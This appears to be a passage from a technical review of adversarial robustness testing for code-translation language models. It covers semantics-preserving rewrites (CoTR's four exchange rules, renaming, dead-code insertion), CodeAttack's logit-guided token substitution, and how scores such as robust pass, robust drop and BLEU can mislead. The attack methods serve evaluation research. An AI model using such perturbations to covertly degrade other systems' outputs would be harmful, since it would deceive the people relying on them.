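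The first family covers layout and comments. A tester can add blank lines to a Java program, or delete, move and invent comments. The compiler ignores these changes, so a model whose translation breaks is relying on text that has no effect on the program. Placing the comment `// returns the largest element` above `sumRaised` would show whether a model follows the comment or the code. Fewer than a tenth of the papers in the review change comments. Layout can't always be changed freely, because indentation in Python affects what the program does. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) gives altered indentation and inconsistent renaming as examples of small edits that can cause functional errors.

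Renaming is the most common family and appears in 86.5% of the papers. The new name may be a similar word, a template such as `var1`, a name from another program or a random string like `Bq41wD71`. A random string removes a clue to what the code does, while a misleading name, such as `max` for a function that adds numbers, gives a false clue. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, use a distinction between the formal channel of code, which the machine executes, and the natural channel, the names and comments that help people understand it. Renaming tests how much a model depends on the natural channel. A valid rewrite must change every use of the name and choose a new one that is not already in use. In `sumRaised`, renaming the parameter `t` to `s` would clash with the running total, which is already called `s`, and the function would no longer compile.

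Inserting dead code, as 64.5% of the papers do, tests whether a model can handle irrelevant code. The insertion is typically an unused variable or a branch that never runs, such as `if (1 == 0)` followed by a print statement. A translation is correct whether it keeps or drops the extra code. Insertions also lengthen the input, and if the input exceeds the model's limit, the model fails because it never received the whole program. Yang and colleagues' Java functions average 100 tokens and all have fewer than 256, so a few extra lines would fit within their 350-token limit.

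Inserting dead code can stop a program from compiling. Asgari and colleagues mention both `if(false)` and `while(false)` blocks, but a Java compiler accepts the first and rejects the second because its body is unreachable. Yang and colleagues classify adding a print statement at a random place as preserving behaviour, which is true only if the tests check the return value and ignore printed output.

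The last family replaces one construct with an equivalent one, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop, `8` with `2 * 4`, or an `if` statement with a conditional expression. These replacements change the syntax of the computation but not the names, so they come closest to testing whether a model has learned what a construct does or only which target construct usually goes with it.

### The four CoTR rules

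CoTR uses only exchanges. Yang and colleagues considered five and dropped the one that swaps `switch` for `if`, because Python had no comparable statement before version 3.10. The other four look like this on the running example:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loop exchange | `for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) { … }` | `int i = 0; while (i < a.length) { … i++; }` |
| Expression exchange | `s += t;` | `s = s + t;` |
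| Permuted branches | `if (a[i] > t) s += a[i]; else s += t;` | `if (a[i] <= t) s += t; else s += a[i];` |
| Condition exchange | `a[i] > t` | `t < a[i]` |

CoTR's loop exchange converts `for` loops to `while` loops and vice versa in Java, but only `for` to `while` in Python. Python's `for` steps through a collection, so many `while` loops have no simple `for` equivalent.

Expression exchange covers the five operators `+=`, `-=`, `*=`, `/=` and `%=`. It is the mildest of the four transformations because it adds only two tokens to the statement and leaves everything else in place.

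Permuting branches means swapping the `if` and `else` parts and negating the condition. `>` becomes `<=`, `==` becomes `!=`, and `&&` becomes `||` with both sides negated. A model has to match each branch to the new condition. If it writes the more familiar `a[i] > t` but keeps the branches in their new order, its translation returns 11 instead of 17 for the array 3, 8, 5 and `t` = 4. Yang and colleagues' list of rules describes this rule as swapping two independent statements, but their example and implementation swap branches.

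Condition exchange swaps the two sides of a comparison and mirrors the operator, so `>` becomes `<`. It doesn't negate the condition or move the branches. CoTR applies it only where a single operator stands between two different variables. Read strictly, this restriction would exclude `a[i] > t`, since `a[i]` is an array element, although the rewrite in the table is valid.

The rules can follow one another. Applying all four gives:

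```java
static int sumRaised(int[] a, int t) {
    int s = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < a.length) {
        if (t >= a[i]) s = s + t; else s += a[i];
        i++;
    }
    return s;
}
```

For 3, 8, 5 and `t` = 4, this version adds 4, 8 and 5, as the original does. Permuting the branches turned `a[i] > t` into `a[i] <= t`, and condition exchange then turned that into `t >= a[i]`. CoTR wrote out only one of the two `+=` statements because it applies each rule at one place, chosen at random when there are several. It then searches the possible combinations for one that makes the model fail.

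### Should a test include renaming and insertion?

Yang and colleagues judged 18 published rules by whether they preserve three things: behaviour, informativeness and readability. By informativeness they mean what the text tells a human reader about the program's purpose. Some of their verdicts are:

| Rule | Example | Behaviour | Informativeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a method | `count` → `f` | kept | lost | lost |
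| Swap a library function | `np.add()` → `np.sinc()` | lost | lost | lost |
| Add an unreachable branch | `if (1==0): print(0)` | kept | lost | lost |
| Repeat an assignment | `a=1;` → `a=1;a=1;` | kept | kept | lost |
| Wrap code in try and catch | `try{A}catch(B){C}` | kept | lost | kept |
| Exchange a loop | `for` → `while` | kept | kept | kept |

Only the exchange rules keep all three, so CoTR leaves out every rule for renaming and insertion. Renaming a method from `count` to `f`, for instance, removes information about its purpose. If a model fails after that change, we can't attribute the failure to form alone.

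That is a good reason to report renaming separately, but it seems a weak reason to leave it out. Translation rarely depends on names. Anyone who knows both languages can translate `sumRaised` line by line when it is called `f`, because the loop and the comparison contain everything the Python version needs. Organisations also want automatic translation most for old systems, whose code often has cryptic names and branches nobody has used for years, so a model that copes only with tidy code is of limited use there.

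Renaming also changes identifiers, which the models appear to rely on, so a test without it could miss a weakness. Jha and Reddy base their method on earlier findings that CodeBERT gives more attention to keywords and identifiers than to other tokens.

Yang and colleagues gave each rule a single verdict, based on their own judgement. But the loss from renaming depends on the new name. Replacing `number` with `size`, their example for local variables, misleads the reader, while replacing `number` with `num` hardly matters.

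Excluding identifier renaming makes CoTR's results easier to interpret but narrower. A failure under its rules is hard to blame on the test, but a model that passes could still do poorly on badly named code. Yang and colleagues partly make up for this by running two renaming methods for comparison. ALERT uses CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to suggest natural substitutes for identifiers, and RADAR uses similar words, typos and look-alike spellings.

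### How people rated the rewrites

Yang and colleagues also asked people to rate the rewrites, using 159 pairs of programs from successful attacks by RADAR, ALERT and CoTR. Five graduates with several years of experience in Java and Python scored each rewrite from 0 to 4 for informativeness and readability. The raters didn't know which method had produced each rewrite, the questionnaires came in random order, and nobody rated more than 50 programs in half a day.

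The sample questionnaire shows a Python function called `maxDistance` with three rewrites. One writes out `dist += fuel // n` as `dist = dist + fuel // n`. Another changes the function's name to the misspelt `totalDistnce`, and the third changes it to `maximumDistance` and renames the argument `n` to `m`. The average scores were:

| Method | What it changes | Informativeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
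| RADAR | names | 3.25 | 3.47 |
| ALERT | names | 3.45 | 3.50 |
| CoTR | loops, expressions, branches, conditions | 3.64 | 3.55 |

CoTR came first on both informativeness and readability, and Yang and colleagues take this as support for their approach. Its lead in informativeness is 0.39 over RADAR and 0.19 over ALERT, which fits the idea that names carry information. Its lead in readability is only 0.08 over RADAR and 0.05 over ALERT. Yang and colleagues used five raters and did not report how much the raters disagreed, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

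These scores are good evidence that people can read CoTR's rewrites without trouble, but they give little reason to exclude renaming, since the raters found ALERT's renamed programs almost as readable. The study included no programs with inserted code, so the verdicts on that kind of rewrite remain untested.

### Rules that look safe and aren't

Every CoTR rule preserves behaviour on the running example, but none of the four does so on every program. The usual recipe for loop exchange, which Asgari and colleagues give as a template, moves the update step to the end of the loop body. Consider a loop that skips negative elements:

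```java
for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
}
```

The template turns it into this:

```java
int i = 0;
while (i < a.length) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

In the `for` loop, `continue` jumps to `i++`. In the `while` loop, it jumps to the condition and skips `i++`, so for the array 3, −1, 5 the program stays at the second element forever. Tests catch this fault only if they include an array with a negative element. Copying the update in front of each `continue` avoids the fault, as does leaving such loops unchanged.

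The template also leaves the variable `i` in scope after the loop, so the function won't compile if it later declares another `int i`.

Expression exchange can stop a program from compiling or change what it does. In Java, `b += 1` compiles when `b` is a byte because `+=` converts the result back to a byte. Replacing it with `b = b + 1` causes a compile error, because `b + 1` is an `int` and can't be stored in a byte without an explicit conversion. The `+=` operator also evaluates its left-hand side only once, so `a[i++] += 1` moves `i` forward by one, while `a[i++] = a[i++] + 1` moves it by two and reads the wrong element.

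Python lists cause a quieter problem:

```python
def extend(a, b):
    a += b
    return a
```

For lists, `a += b` adds the new elements to the existing list, while `a = a + b` builds a new one. Both versions return the same value, but the caller and the function refer to the same list, so only the first version changes the caller's list. Test cases that compare only return values can't detect this difference.

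Permuting branches can change what a program does when the condition compares floating-point numbers. Any ordering comparison with NaN, the result of calculations such as 0.0 / 0.0, is false. If `x` is NaN, `x > t` is false and the original program takes the `else` branch. The rewritten condition, `x <= t`, is also false, so the rewritten program takes its `else` branch, which contains the code from the original `if` branch. Writing the condition as `!(x > t)` avoids the problem.

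Swapping the sides of a comparison is unsafe when evaluating one side affects the other. Java evaluates operands from left to right, so `a[i++] > a[i]` compares an element with the one after it. The swapped form, `a[i] < a[i++]`, compares an element with itself and is always false. CoTR avoids this problem because it only swaps comparisons between two plain variables.

Asgari and colleagues' review includes condition splitting, which is not a CoTR rule. It turns `if (a && b)` into `if (a) if (b)`. If the original statement has an `else`, the split changes what the program does, because Java attaches the `else` to the inner `if`, so neither branch runs when `a` is false.

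Yang and colleagues describe no checks for `continue`, bytes, shared lists or NaN. They rely on the test cases, which catch a rewrite that doesn't compile or never ends on a test input. This is probably enough for scoring. But CoTR also adds rewritten pairs to the training data, and there it may not be enough, because the model would learn from faulty rewrites. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that writing test cases for all of these pairs would be laborious and error-prone.

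### Changes that need not preserve the program

Some robustness studies change the input in ways that alter or destroy the program. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests four kinds of change on several tasks, including translation between Java and C# on the CodeXGLUE pairs.

One of the rewrites deletes part of the syntax tree. The algorithm picks a random node directly above some of the tree's leaves, removes everything below it and prints the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the line `this.functionName = functionName;` in a Java constructor becomes `= functionName;`. If the deletion hit the comparison in `sumRaised`, the result would be `if () s += a[i]; else s += t;`. No translator could tell whether the missing condition was `a[i] > t` or its opposite, yet the reference translation still has the original comparison.

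Two further changes keep all the tokens but reorder them by walking through the tree. A breadth-first walk lists the tokens level by level, starting nearest the root. A depth-first walk follows each branch to its end before starting the next. Chen and colleagues argue that these sequences hold the same information as the program, so a robust model should be able to use them. But they concede that the sequences may lose some of the program's meaning, for example when a condition ends up far from the code that depends on it.

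Their examples raise another doubt because the depth-first sequences run almost exactly backwards, whereas a left-to-right depth-first walk would return the tokens in their original order. In one function, the comparison `b > a` becomes `a > b`, so a model that translates the sequence literally produces the opposite of the comparison in the reference.

CodeAttack makes smaller changes. Jha and Reddy hide each token in turn and measure how much the model's scores for its output fall. They then replace the most influential tokens with suggestions from CodeBERT until output quality drops by a set amount. A replacement must belong to the same class as the original, such as keyword or identifier, but it may have one more or one fewer operator, counting brackets and semicolons as operators. Jha and Reddy compare these changes to typing errors.

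The changes often break the program. In one C# example, the loop header `for (int j = 0; j < mbr.NumColumns; j++)` becomes `for (int j > 0; jj < mbr.NumColumns; j++)`, which is invalid C# and uses a variable that doesn't exist. Three people checked a random sample of 60 altered programs per method, and judged 70% of CodeAttack's C# programs, 60% of its Java programs and 76% of its Python programs to be syntactically correct. Correct syntax doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Separately, three raters gave the altered programs 4.14 out of 5 for how well they could understand them, but people can often guess what a damaged program was meant to do even when it isn't equivalent to the original.

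When an edit may change what a program does, a failure on the edited program is weaker evidence of brittleness. Suppose an edit turns `s += a[i]` into `s -= a[i]` in the running example. A faithful translator writes `s -= a[i]` in Python and loses credit because the reference has a plus sign, while a model that ignored the edit would score higher. The test then rewards guessing what the programmer meant, which can hide a real bug. If a deletion removes information the translation needs, even a perfect translator fails.

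Both studies also scored translations by similarity to a reference translation, without test cases, so they could not distinguish a broken translation from a correct translation of a changed program.

Such tests are still useful for showing how a model reacts to damaged or incomplete code, such as a file that somebody is still editing. But an organisation porting a working system starts from code that compiles, so the results have little relevance to it.

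Chen and colleagues' fourth change, which they call a signature attack, can preserve behaviour, unlike the first three. They describe it as replacing a function's signature with a random word from the vocabulary. A signature normally includes the parameters, but in their examples only the name changes: `max` becomes `sum`, and `dailymotion_download` becomes `sum` with its parameters intact. The attack is therefore a form of renaming, and a model that handles it correctly should use the new name in its translation.

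Whether that counts as correct depends on the reference translation. Chen and colleagues say they leave the targets unchanged when they train on altered programs, but they don't say whether the test references kept the old names. Their scores suggest that the references changed along with the source programs. If the references had kept the old names, a faithful translation of a renamed function could never match its reference exactly, yet CodeT5's exact matches, averaged over the two directions, fell only from 66.45% to 61.80%. The attack may instead have renamed few functions, but that fits badly with PLBART's drop in exact matches from 64.80% to 34.15% under the same attack.

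## Finding the rewrite that fails and scoring the loss

The four CoTR rules turn most programs into several equivalent versions. To get a score, a tester has to choose which versions the model translates and how to count a failure on one of them.

### CoTR's search

Yang and colleagues run the same procedure on each of their 200 test programs:

1. Translate the original and run its five test cases on the translation. If any test fails, keep the original and go to the next program.
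2. Generate every version that the rules allow, and drop any that fails the test cases itself.
3. If no version is left, keep the original.
4. Translate the versions one by one and test each translation. Keep the first version whose translation fails.
5. If every translation passes, keep the original.

The search produces a second set of 200 programs, in which a harmful rewrite replaces the original wherever the search found one. The model's pass rate on this set is its robust pass.

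Each of the four rules is either applied or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One combination applies no rules, so a program has at most 15 rewrites. Yang and colleagues also describe the search space as all strings over the letters L, E, P and C, one for each rule, which would make order matter. If each letter could appear at most once, there would be 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 non-empty strings. But order rarely changes the result. In the running example, permuting the branches and then exchanging the condition gives `t >= a[i]`, and so does the reverse order.

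Many programs have far fewer than 15 rewrites. A function with one `if` statement, no loop and no shorthand assignment has at most three. If no rule applies to a program, it counts as a survivor even though the model was never tested on a rewrite of it.

Yang and colleagues prefer this search to faster heuristics because they say it guarantees that no adversarial example is overlooked. The search does cover every combination of rules, but not every place where a rule can apply. `sumRaised` has two `+=` statements, and CoTR rewrites one of them at random. Switching each one separately would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 versions of the function, 31 of them rewrites. CoTR tries 15, and a second run with other random choices could give a different result.

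The search also can't rank the failing rewrites it finds. Formally, it picks the version with the lowest score, but the score is 1 if the translation passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so all failing versions tie. The version it keeps may combine four rules when one of them would have been enough to break the translation.

The search takes little compute. For a model that translates 152 of the originals correctly, it needs at most 152 × 15 = 2,280 further translations and 11,400 test runs.

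### Guided search and random sampling

Trying everything is impossible when a rewrite can replace any token. If a program has 30 replaceable tokens and each has 50 possible substitutes, there are 1,500 single changes and more than a million pairs. CodeAttack therefore uses the model's own scores to decide where to look. Jha and Reddy mask one input token at a time and compute an influence score for it:

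```
influence of token i = Σₜ oₜ − Σₜ o′ₜ
```

oₜ is the logit, the raw score before softmax, of the model's output token at step *t*, and o′ₜ is the corresponding logit when token *i* is masked. CodeAttack goes through the tokens from most to least influential, trying up to 50 of CodeBERT's suggestions for each, until the CodeBLEU of the translation has fallen by a set amount. It may change up to 40% of the tokens, and the altered program must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.

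The ranking reduces the number of queries the attack needs. CodeAttack took about 37 queries per program to attack CodeT5 on C#-to-Java translation and changed 2.6 tokens on average. BERT-Attack, a method for ordinary text, needed 164 queries. A variant of CodeAttack that picked tokens at random needed more queries and degraded the translations less.

One weakness of the influence score is that its two sums can cover outputs of different lengths. Suppose the original output has 20 tokens with a logit of 10 each, and masking an input token gives an output of 22 tokens with a logit of 9.5 each. The model is less certain at every step, but the influence is 200 − 209 = −9, so the masked token ranks near the bottom.

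CodeAttack needs the model's logits and a reference translation, while CoTR needs only the translated program and test cases. An outside tester often can't get logits from a commercial service, which makes CoTR's search easier to apply to large models.

A third approach is to draw rewrites at random. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for code generation, where a model writes or completes a function from a description. It avoids searches that rely on feedback from the model, because they take more computation and make it hard to keep the rewrites natural. For each kind of change, it draws five random versions of the prompt and counts the model as robust on a problem only if it solves all five. Wang, Li and colleagues also varied the number of versions from one to ten with CodeGen's 16-billion-parameter model. The measured loss in performance grew with the number of versions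 and then began to level off, while the computation rose in proportion, and they recommend five.

Because the loss grows with the number of tries, scores from different searches aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues combine all six kinds of syntax change into one score, so a model may have to solve up to 30 versions of a problem. CodeGen's score fell from 57.1% to 3.8% on one set of Python problems, a relative loss of 93%. CoTR's relative losses range from 14% to 48%, but on a different task and with at most 15 tries. We can therefore conclude little from the gap about whether translation models are sturdier.

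Testers have also used gradients and evolutionary algorithms to find rewrites. Asgari and colleagues recommend comparing all these techniques on shared benchmarks and reporting the number of queries, the number of changed tokens and the running time.

### Pass@1, robust pass and robust drop

Yang and colleagues took their two robustness scores from ReCode. For a set of *N* programs, the definitions as CoTR applies them are:

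```
Pass@1 = (programs whose translation passes all tests) / N
RP@1   = (programs that pass as written and in every rewrite tried) / N
RD@1   = 1 − RP@1 / Pass@1
```

CodeT5's results from Java to Python show how they fit together:

| | Programs | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original | 152 | 76.0% |
| Lost to at least one rewrite | 32 | 16.0% |
| Correct on the original and on every rewrite tried | 120 | 60.0% |

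The robust drop is 1 − 60/76 = 32/152 = 21.05%. Pass@1 fell by 16 percentage points, and CodeT5 lost 21% of the programs it had translated correctly. The two figures are easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues write that CoTR reduces Pass@1 by at least 17.97% on Java-to-Python translation, which is a relative loss. UniXcoder's Pass@1 fell from 64.0% to 52.5%, or 11.5 points.

Robust pass and robust drop can also lead to different conclusions. From Python to Java, CodeT5 translated 140 originals correctly, and 120 of them stayed correct after rewriting. The robust pass is again 60%, but the robust drop is only 14.29%. Robust pass is more useful to an organisation that wants to know how often translations will be correct whatever the coding style, while robust drop is more useful for studying how much a model depends on form.

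The robust drop is hard to interpret when Pass@1 is low. From Java to Python, CodeBERT translated 81 originals correctly and lost 32 of them, as many as CodeT5 lost, so its robust drop is 39.5%. A larger share of CodeBERT's correct translations was fragile, but the 81 programs it translated correctly are probably easier on average than CodeT5's 152, so the two percentages describe different sets of programs. A model that can translate only 20 trivial functions, and never loses any of them, would have a robust drop of zero.

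Absolute counts of changes have the opposite bias, because a weak model has few correct solutions that a rewrite could break. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-J, which solved 12% of one set of problems, changed its result on 11% of them after the descriptions were reworded. The largest CodeGen model solved 31% and changed its result on 35%. They recommend reporting absolute and relative scores together.

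### How much 200 programs can show

Another 200 test programs of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a pass rate *p* measured on *n* programs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of *p*. At *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 200, the standard error is 3.0 points, so the 95% interval for CodeT5's Pass@1 is roughly 70% to 82%. Narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 1,750 programs.

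The same formula applies to both losses. The 16-point fall is 32 programs out of 200, with an interval of about 11 to 21 points. The robust drop is 32 out of 152, with an interval of about 15% to 28%. A small denominator makes the interval very wide. PLBART translated only 45 programs correctly from Python to Java and lost 11 of them, so its robust drop of 24% could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 37%.

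Many differences between models are smaller than this uncertainty. NatGen's robust drop from Java to Python was 19.05% (28 of 147), against CodeT5's 21.05%, and we can't tell from these numbers which of the two is less brittle. The formula also leaves out uncertainty from the random seed. Yang and colleagues list a single seed for their experiments, and fine-tuning the same model with another seed would probably change which programs it gets right.

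Rabbi and Yang (2026) show in *HEJ-Robust* how small samples can mislead. They tested CodeT5 and PLBART on program repair, in which the model translates a buggy Java function into a fixed one, and counted a bug as fixed if at least one of ten attempts passed the tests (Pass@10). One of their rewrites, which flips a Boolean variable and negates its later uses, applied to only seven bugs. On these, the Pass@10 of the base version of PLBART appeared to improve by 78%, from 12.5% to 22.22%.

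No whole number of bugs out of seven gives either figure. They equal 1/8 and 2/9, and other scores in the same results follow the same pattern, so the calculation seems to have added the number of fixed bugs to the denominator. If so, PLBART went from fixing one bug to fixing two. Rabbi and Yang treat the improvement as noise and leave this rewrite out of their main conclusions.

Generating more test cases doesn't always help. One rewrite, which swaps the two sides of `==` and `!=`, produced 603 test cases from a dataset of only 164 programs. Versions of the same program tend to succeed or fail together, so the 603 cases carry less information than 603 separate programs would. Asgari and colleagues call for confidence intervals and significance tests in this kind of research.

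### A score that can only fall

CoTR never rewrites a program that the model mistranslates, so the robust pass can't be higher than Pass@1. But a rewrite can also fix a failure. A model that mistranslates a program with a `while` loop may translate the `for` version correctly.

Suppose a model translates 120 of 200 programs correctly in every version and 16 wrongly in every version. Each version of the other 64 has an independent 50% chance of being translated correctly. On the originals, about 32 of those 64 are translated correctly, so Pass@1 is 152/200 = 76%. CoTR then tries up to 15 rewrites of each program that passed. Nearly all of the 32 fail at least once, which leaves about 120 programs that pass every version and a robust drop of about 21%.

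The hypothetical model matches CodeT5's numbers, but it is no worse on rewritten programs than on the originals. Its average pass rate is 76% on both, because the 32 toss-ups that failed in their original form would pass half the time if rewritten. CodeT5 probably doesn't behave like this, since its failures are unlikely to be independent. Still, CoTR's score can't distinguish a model that does worse on rewritten programs from one that is inconsistent on hard programs and gains as many passes as it loses. Testing rewrites of the 48 failed programs as well would settle the question and require at most 720 more translations.

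Wang and colleagues' Robust Relative score is the share of problems that a model either solves as written but fails in some rewritten version, or fails as written but solves in some rewritten version. The second kind of change, a repair, is common. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, a CodeGen model with 2 billion parameters solved 38 problems as written and 20 in all of their reworded versions. Its result changed on 34 problems, and these figures imply that between 8 and 16 of the changes were repairs.

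The range is that wide because ReCode defines robust pass slightly differently from CoTR. ReCode requires a correct answer on every rewritten version but doesn't check the original problem, so the model may have failed a few of the 20 problems in their original form.

### Worst case, average and best case

Testers can combine the results for several versions of a program by taking the worst, the average or the best. If a model translates 13 of 15 versions correctly, its worst-case score for that program is 0, its average is 0.87, and its best-case score is 1.

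The worst case shows whether any harmless change of style breaks the translation. The average is closer to what an organisation will experience when it translates each program once, because its old code is in whatever style its programmers used and nobody picks the most harmful of 15 versions. As a compromise, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports both a strict score, which requires a correct answer on all five versions of a prompt, and how often a model answers only some of them correctly.

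Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, tested a system that translates C into Rust with a large language model. They applied 51 kinds of rewrite to 50 C files, drew 10,000 random sets of 20 rewrites and scored each set by its worst, mean and best result. The worst and best scores were far apart, while the mean was practically the same as for unchanged files. Picking the best result raised the share of files translated within five runs by up to 9% over runs on unchanged files.

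Weiss and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether the user can check the output. Their system compiles each Rust program and compares it with the C original by differential testing. A user who can run such a check can translate several versions and keep one that passes, so the best case is attainable. Without a check, the user could end up with the failing version and so has reason to look at the worst case.

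### Random variation that looks like brittleness

Large language models usually sample their output, so the same program can produce a correct translation on one run and a faulty one on the next. Worst-case scoring counts this variation as brittleness. Suppose a model translates a program correctly 95% of the time, whatever its form. The chance that it succeeds on all 15 of 15 independent tries is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. A search over 15 rewrites would report a failure more than half the time, even though the rewrites had no effect.

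The table gives the robust drop that a tester would measure, on average, for a model that isn't sensitive to rewrites at all.

| Chance of success on each run | 1 rewrite | 5 rewrites | 15 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 79% |

One remedy is to remove the randomness. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, as did *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*. Yang and colleagues used beam search with a beam of ten, which always returns the same translation for the same program, so this problem doesn't affect their results for small models. When Wang and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per prompt, Robust Relative rose as they allowed the model more attempts, which they explain by noting that more samples give more chances for a result to change.

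Deterministic decoding doesn't remove near-ties between tokens. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, almost any edit can reverse their order. The resulting failure is real and fits the definition of brittleness, but it doesn't show that the model can't handle `while` loops, because adding a comment might have had the same effect.

The other remedy is to run the unchanged program repeatedly as a control. Weiss and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0.7, which makes outputs vary, ran their system 20 times on the unchanged files, and used the average as the baseline for the rewritten files. This is the right comparison for an average score, but the matching control for a worst-case score is the worst of as many unchanged runs as there are rewrites. In the 95% example, 46% of programs would succeed in all 15 runs whether the inputs were rewritten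 or unchanged, and the tester would correctly report no brittleness.

Controls take many runs, especially to reach a conclusion about a single program. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% with the usual 80% power takes about 140 runs of each version. Pooling runs over many programs needs fewer runs of each, but the result then describes the model in general.

### What five test cases miss

Yang and colleagues' scores depend on five test cases per program. If a faulty translation gives a wrong answer on a fraction *q* of inputs, and the test inputs are a random sample, all five tests miss the fault with probability (1 − *q*)⁵. This is 3% for a fault that shows on half of all inputs and 59% for one that shows on a tenth of them. The real figures are probably lower, because careful testers choose inputs that are more likely than random ones to expose faults, and the students who wrote these tests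 checked one another's work.

Faults that the tests miss raise both Pass@1 and the robust pass, but they can raise or lower the robust drop. When the translation of a rewrite is wrong only on rare inputs, it counts as a success, which hides brittleness. The tests may also miss a fault in the translation of the original but catch a similar one in the translation of a rewrite. The search then records a loss, although the model never translated the program correctly. This second error is more likely when the model has many rewrites to translate, since each one gives the tests another chance to catch a fault.

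### Why text similarity misleads

Text-based scores are especially unsuitable for measuring brittleness. After a rewrite, a good translation often follows the new form of the source program and so differs more from the reference translation, which still has the old form.

BLEU uses the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the reference, and the same share for runs of two, three and four tokens. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. The Python reference for `sumRaised` has 43 tokens, ignoring indentation. If a model's only error is to write `<` where the reference has `>`, the shares are 42/43, 40/42, 38/41 and 36/40, and BLEU is 94 out of 100. The program with this error returns 11 instead of 17 for the array 3, 8, 5 and `t` = 4.

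Suppose the model receives the `while` version and translates it into a Python `while` loop, with `i = 0` before the loop and `i += 1` at the end of the body. This program passes every test. The shares of its 1-grams to 4-grams that match the reference are 38/46, 34/45, 30/44 and 27/43, which gives a BLEU of 72. A tester who relied on BLEU would record a large loss for the correct translation and almost none for the wrong one. Both score zero on exact match.

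In Java-to-Python translation, Yang and colleagues found that NatGen had a higher BLEU than CodeT5 (84.36 against 83.30) and a higher CodeBLEU (80.57 against 79.52), and the two tied on exact match at 27%. But CodeT5 had the higher Pass@1, 76.0% against 73.5%.

This example is weak evidence because the difference in Pass@1 is only five programs. Even if NatGen had solved no program that CodeT5 failed, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance one time in sixteen. CodeGPT-adapter is a stronger example from the same results. It had the highest exact match of the ten models, 27.5%, but translated 18 fewer programs correctly than CodeT5. BLEU also understates large differences in correctness. CodeBERT was 8 points behind CodeT5 on BLEU but 35.5 points behind on Pass@1.

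Rabbi and Yang also found that CodeBLEU was insensitive to the effects of rewriting. When they renamed one local variable in each of 100 buggy programs, PLBART's Pass@10 fell from 14.53% to 6.54% (from 17 fixed bugs to 7, if the above reading of their percentages is right), while its CodeBLEU fell only from 82.11 to 81.91. They conclude that CodeBLEU is an unreliable indicator of robustness and recommend running the code.

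That finding casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' suggestion that CodeBLEU and Soft-EM, which compares two texts character by character, capture large models' resilience better than BLEU does. They based this on scores for the models' translations of altered programs, where losses were smaller under CodeBLEU and Soft-EM than under BLEU. But a metric that barely changes when a translation has faults would also show small losses. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without running the translations.

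### Testing properties of translations

Test cases with known answers exist for only a few hundred programs in most benchmarks. Eniser, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023), in *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models*, instead state general properties that translations should have and search for violations. Some properties concern one translation, for example that it should have as many loops as the source program. Others compare translations of related programs. In simplified notation, where `T` stands for the model, one of these is:

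```
P2 = P1 with one parameter renamed
if T(P1) and T(P2) both compile:
    T(P1) and T(P2) must return the same values
```

Properties of the second kind don't count unavoidable failures against the model. If a source program calls a library function that has no counterpart in the target language, the translations of both versions may fail to compile, in which case the tester records nothing. The comparison also detects rewrites that repair a translation, as well as those that break one.

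Eniser and colleagues wrote 38 properties for testing. They combine five checks with seven changes to the source program:

- The checks cover the number of parameters, the number of conditionals, the number of loops, whether the translation compiles, and its return values.
- Four changes preserve behaviour: renaming a parameter, adding an unused parameter, and adding a conditional or a loop that has no effect.
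- Two changes, replacing a branch condition and removing a loop, can alter behaviour, so no property compares return values after them.
- The last change merges two functions into one, with a new Boolean parameter that selects which of them runs.

The experiments covered TransCoder, TransCoder-IR, DOBF and StarCoder on 545 Java functions, with a budget of 500 or 2,500 tests for each property. Like the two TransCoder models, DOBF learned to translate without parallel pairs. It was pre-trained to restore the names in obfuscated code. StarCoder is a general code model that translates by continuing a prompt.

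| Model | Target language | Properties violated, of 38 | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | C++ | 27 | 8,663 |
| TransCoder-IR | C++ | 30 | 8,603 |
| TransCoder | Python | 30 | 5,777 |
| DOBF | Python | 31 | 5,564 |
| StarCoder | Python | 37 | 11,213 |

The counts are hard to compare across models because some properties penalise correct translations. After Eniser and colleagues added a conditional with no effect, they required the new translation to have more conditionals than the old one. StarCoder violated this property in 86% of the tests, probably because it left out the useless code, as a good programmer might. The return values of its translations changed in only 8% of the tests with the same rewrite, compared with 25% for TransCoder and 17% for DOBF. This property and the corresponding one for loops could account for up to about 3,200 of StarCoder's violations. Without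 those violations, StarCoder's total would still be the highest among the models that translated into Python, but by a smaller margin.

The properties that check compilation and return values are better evidence of brittleness. They also help show whether training on a compiler's intermediate representation makes a model less sensitive to form, which the TransCoder-IR paper did not measure. The table shows how often a behaviour-preserving change to the input altered the result of Java-to-C++ translation.

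| Change to the source program | Compilation: TransCoder | Compilation: TransCoder-IR | Return values: TransCoder | Return values: TransCoder-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a parameter | 14% | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Add an unused parameter | 34% | 36% | 20% | 24% |
| Add a conditional with no effect | 40% | 17% | 45% | 26% |
| Add a loop with no effect | 37% | 28% | 15% | 39% |

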